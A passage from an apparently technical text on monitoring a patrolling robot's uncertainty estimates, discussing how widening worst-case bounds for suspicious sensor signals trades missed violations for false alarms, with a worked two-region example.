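A monitor that runs both checks covers the first two cases. The third requires an independent measurement of the robot's motion, for example from its laser scanner.

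### Wider bounds for suspicious signals

Nenchev and Sotiriadis also suggest treating a suspicious signal as a hostile disturbance by widening the model's bounds on how uncertainty changes. They write that this "preserves soundness", again using the word to mean that violations are not missed. The wider bounds also add false alarms.

Suppose engineers in the two-region example distrust the evidence that the robot is observing a region, and raise the worst-case factor under observation from 0.80 to 0.90. The robot would then have to observe each region for at least 57 per cent of the time, by the formula given earlier, compared with 38.5 per cent before. Two regions would need at least 114 per cent, so no patrol could maintain both in the model. A monitor using the full controlled set would raise an alert at every step once both uncertainties were positive.

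Wider bounds can cover a signal that is somewhat less reliable than expected, but not one that may be entirely false. If the reported position could be anywhere in the workspace, the monitor has to stop using it and rely on another source.
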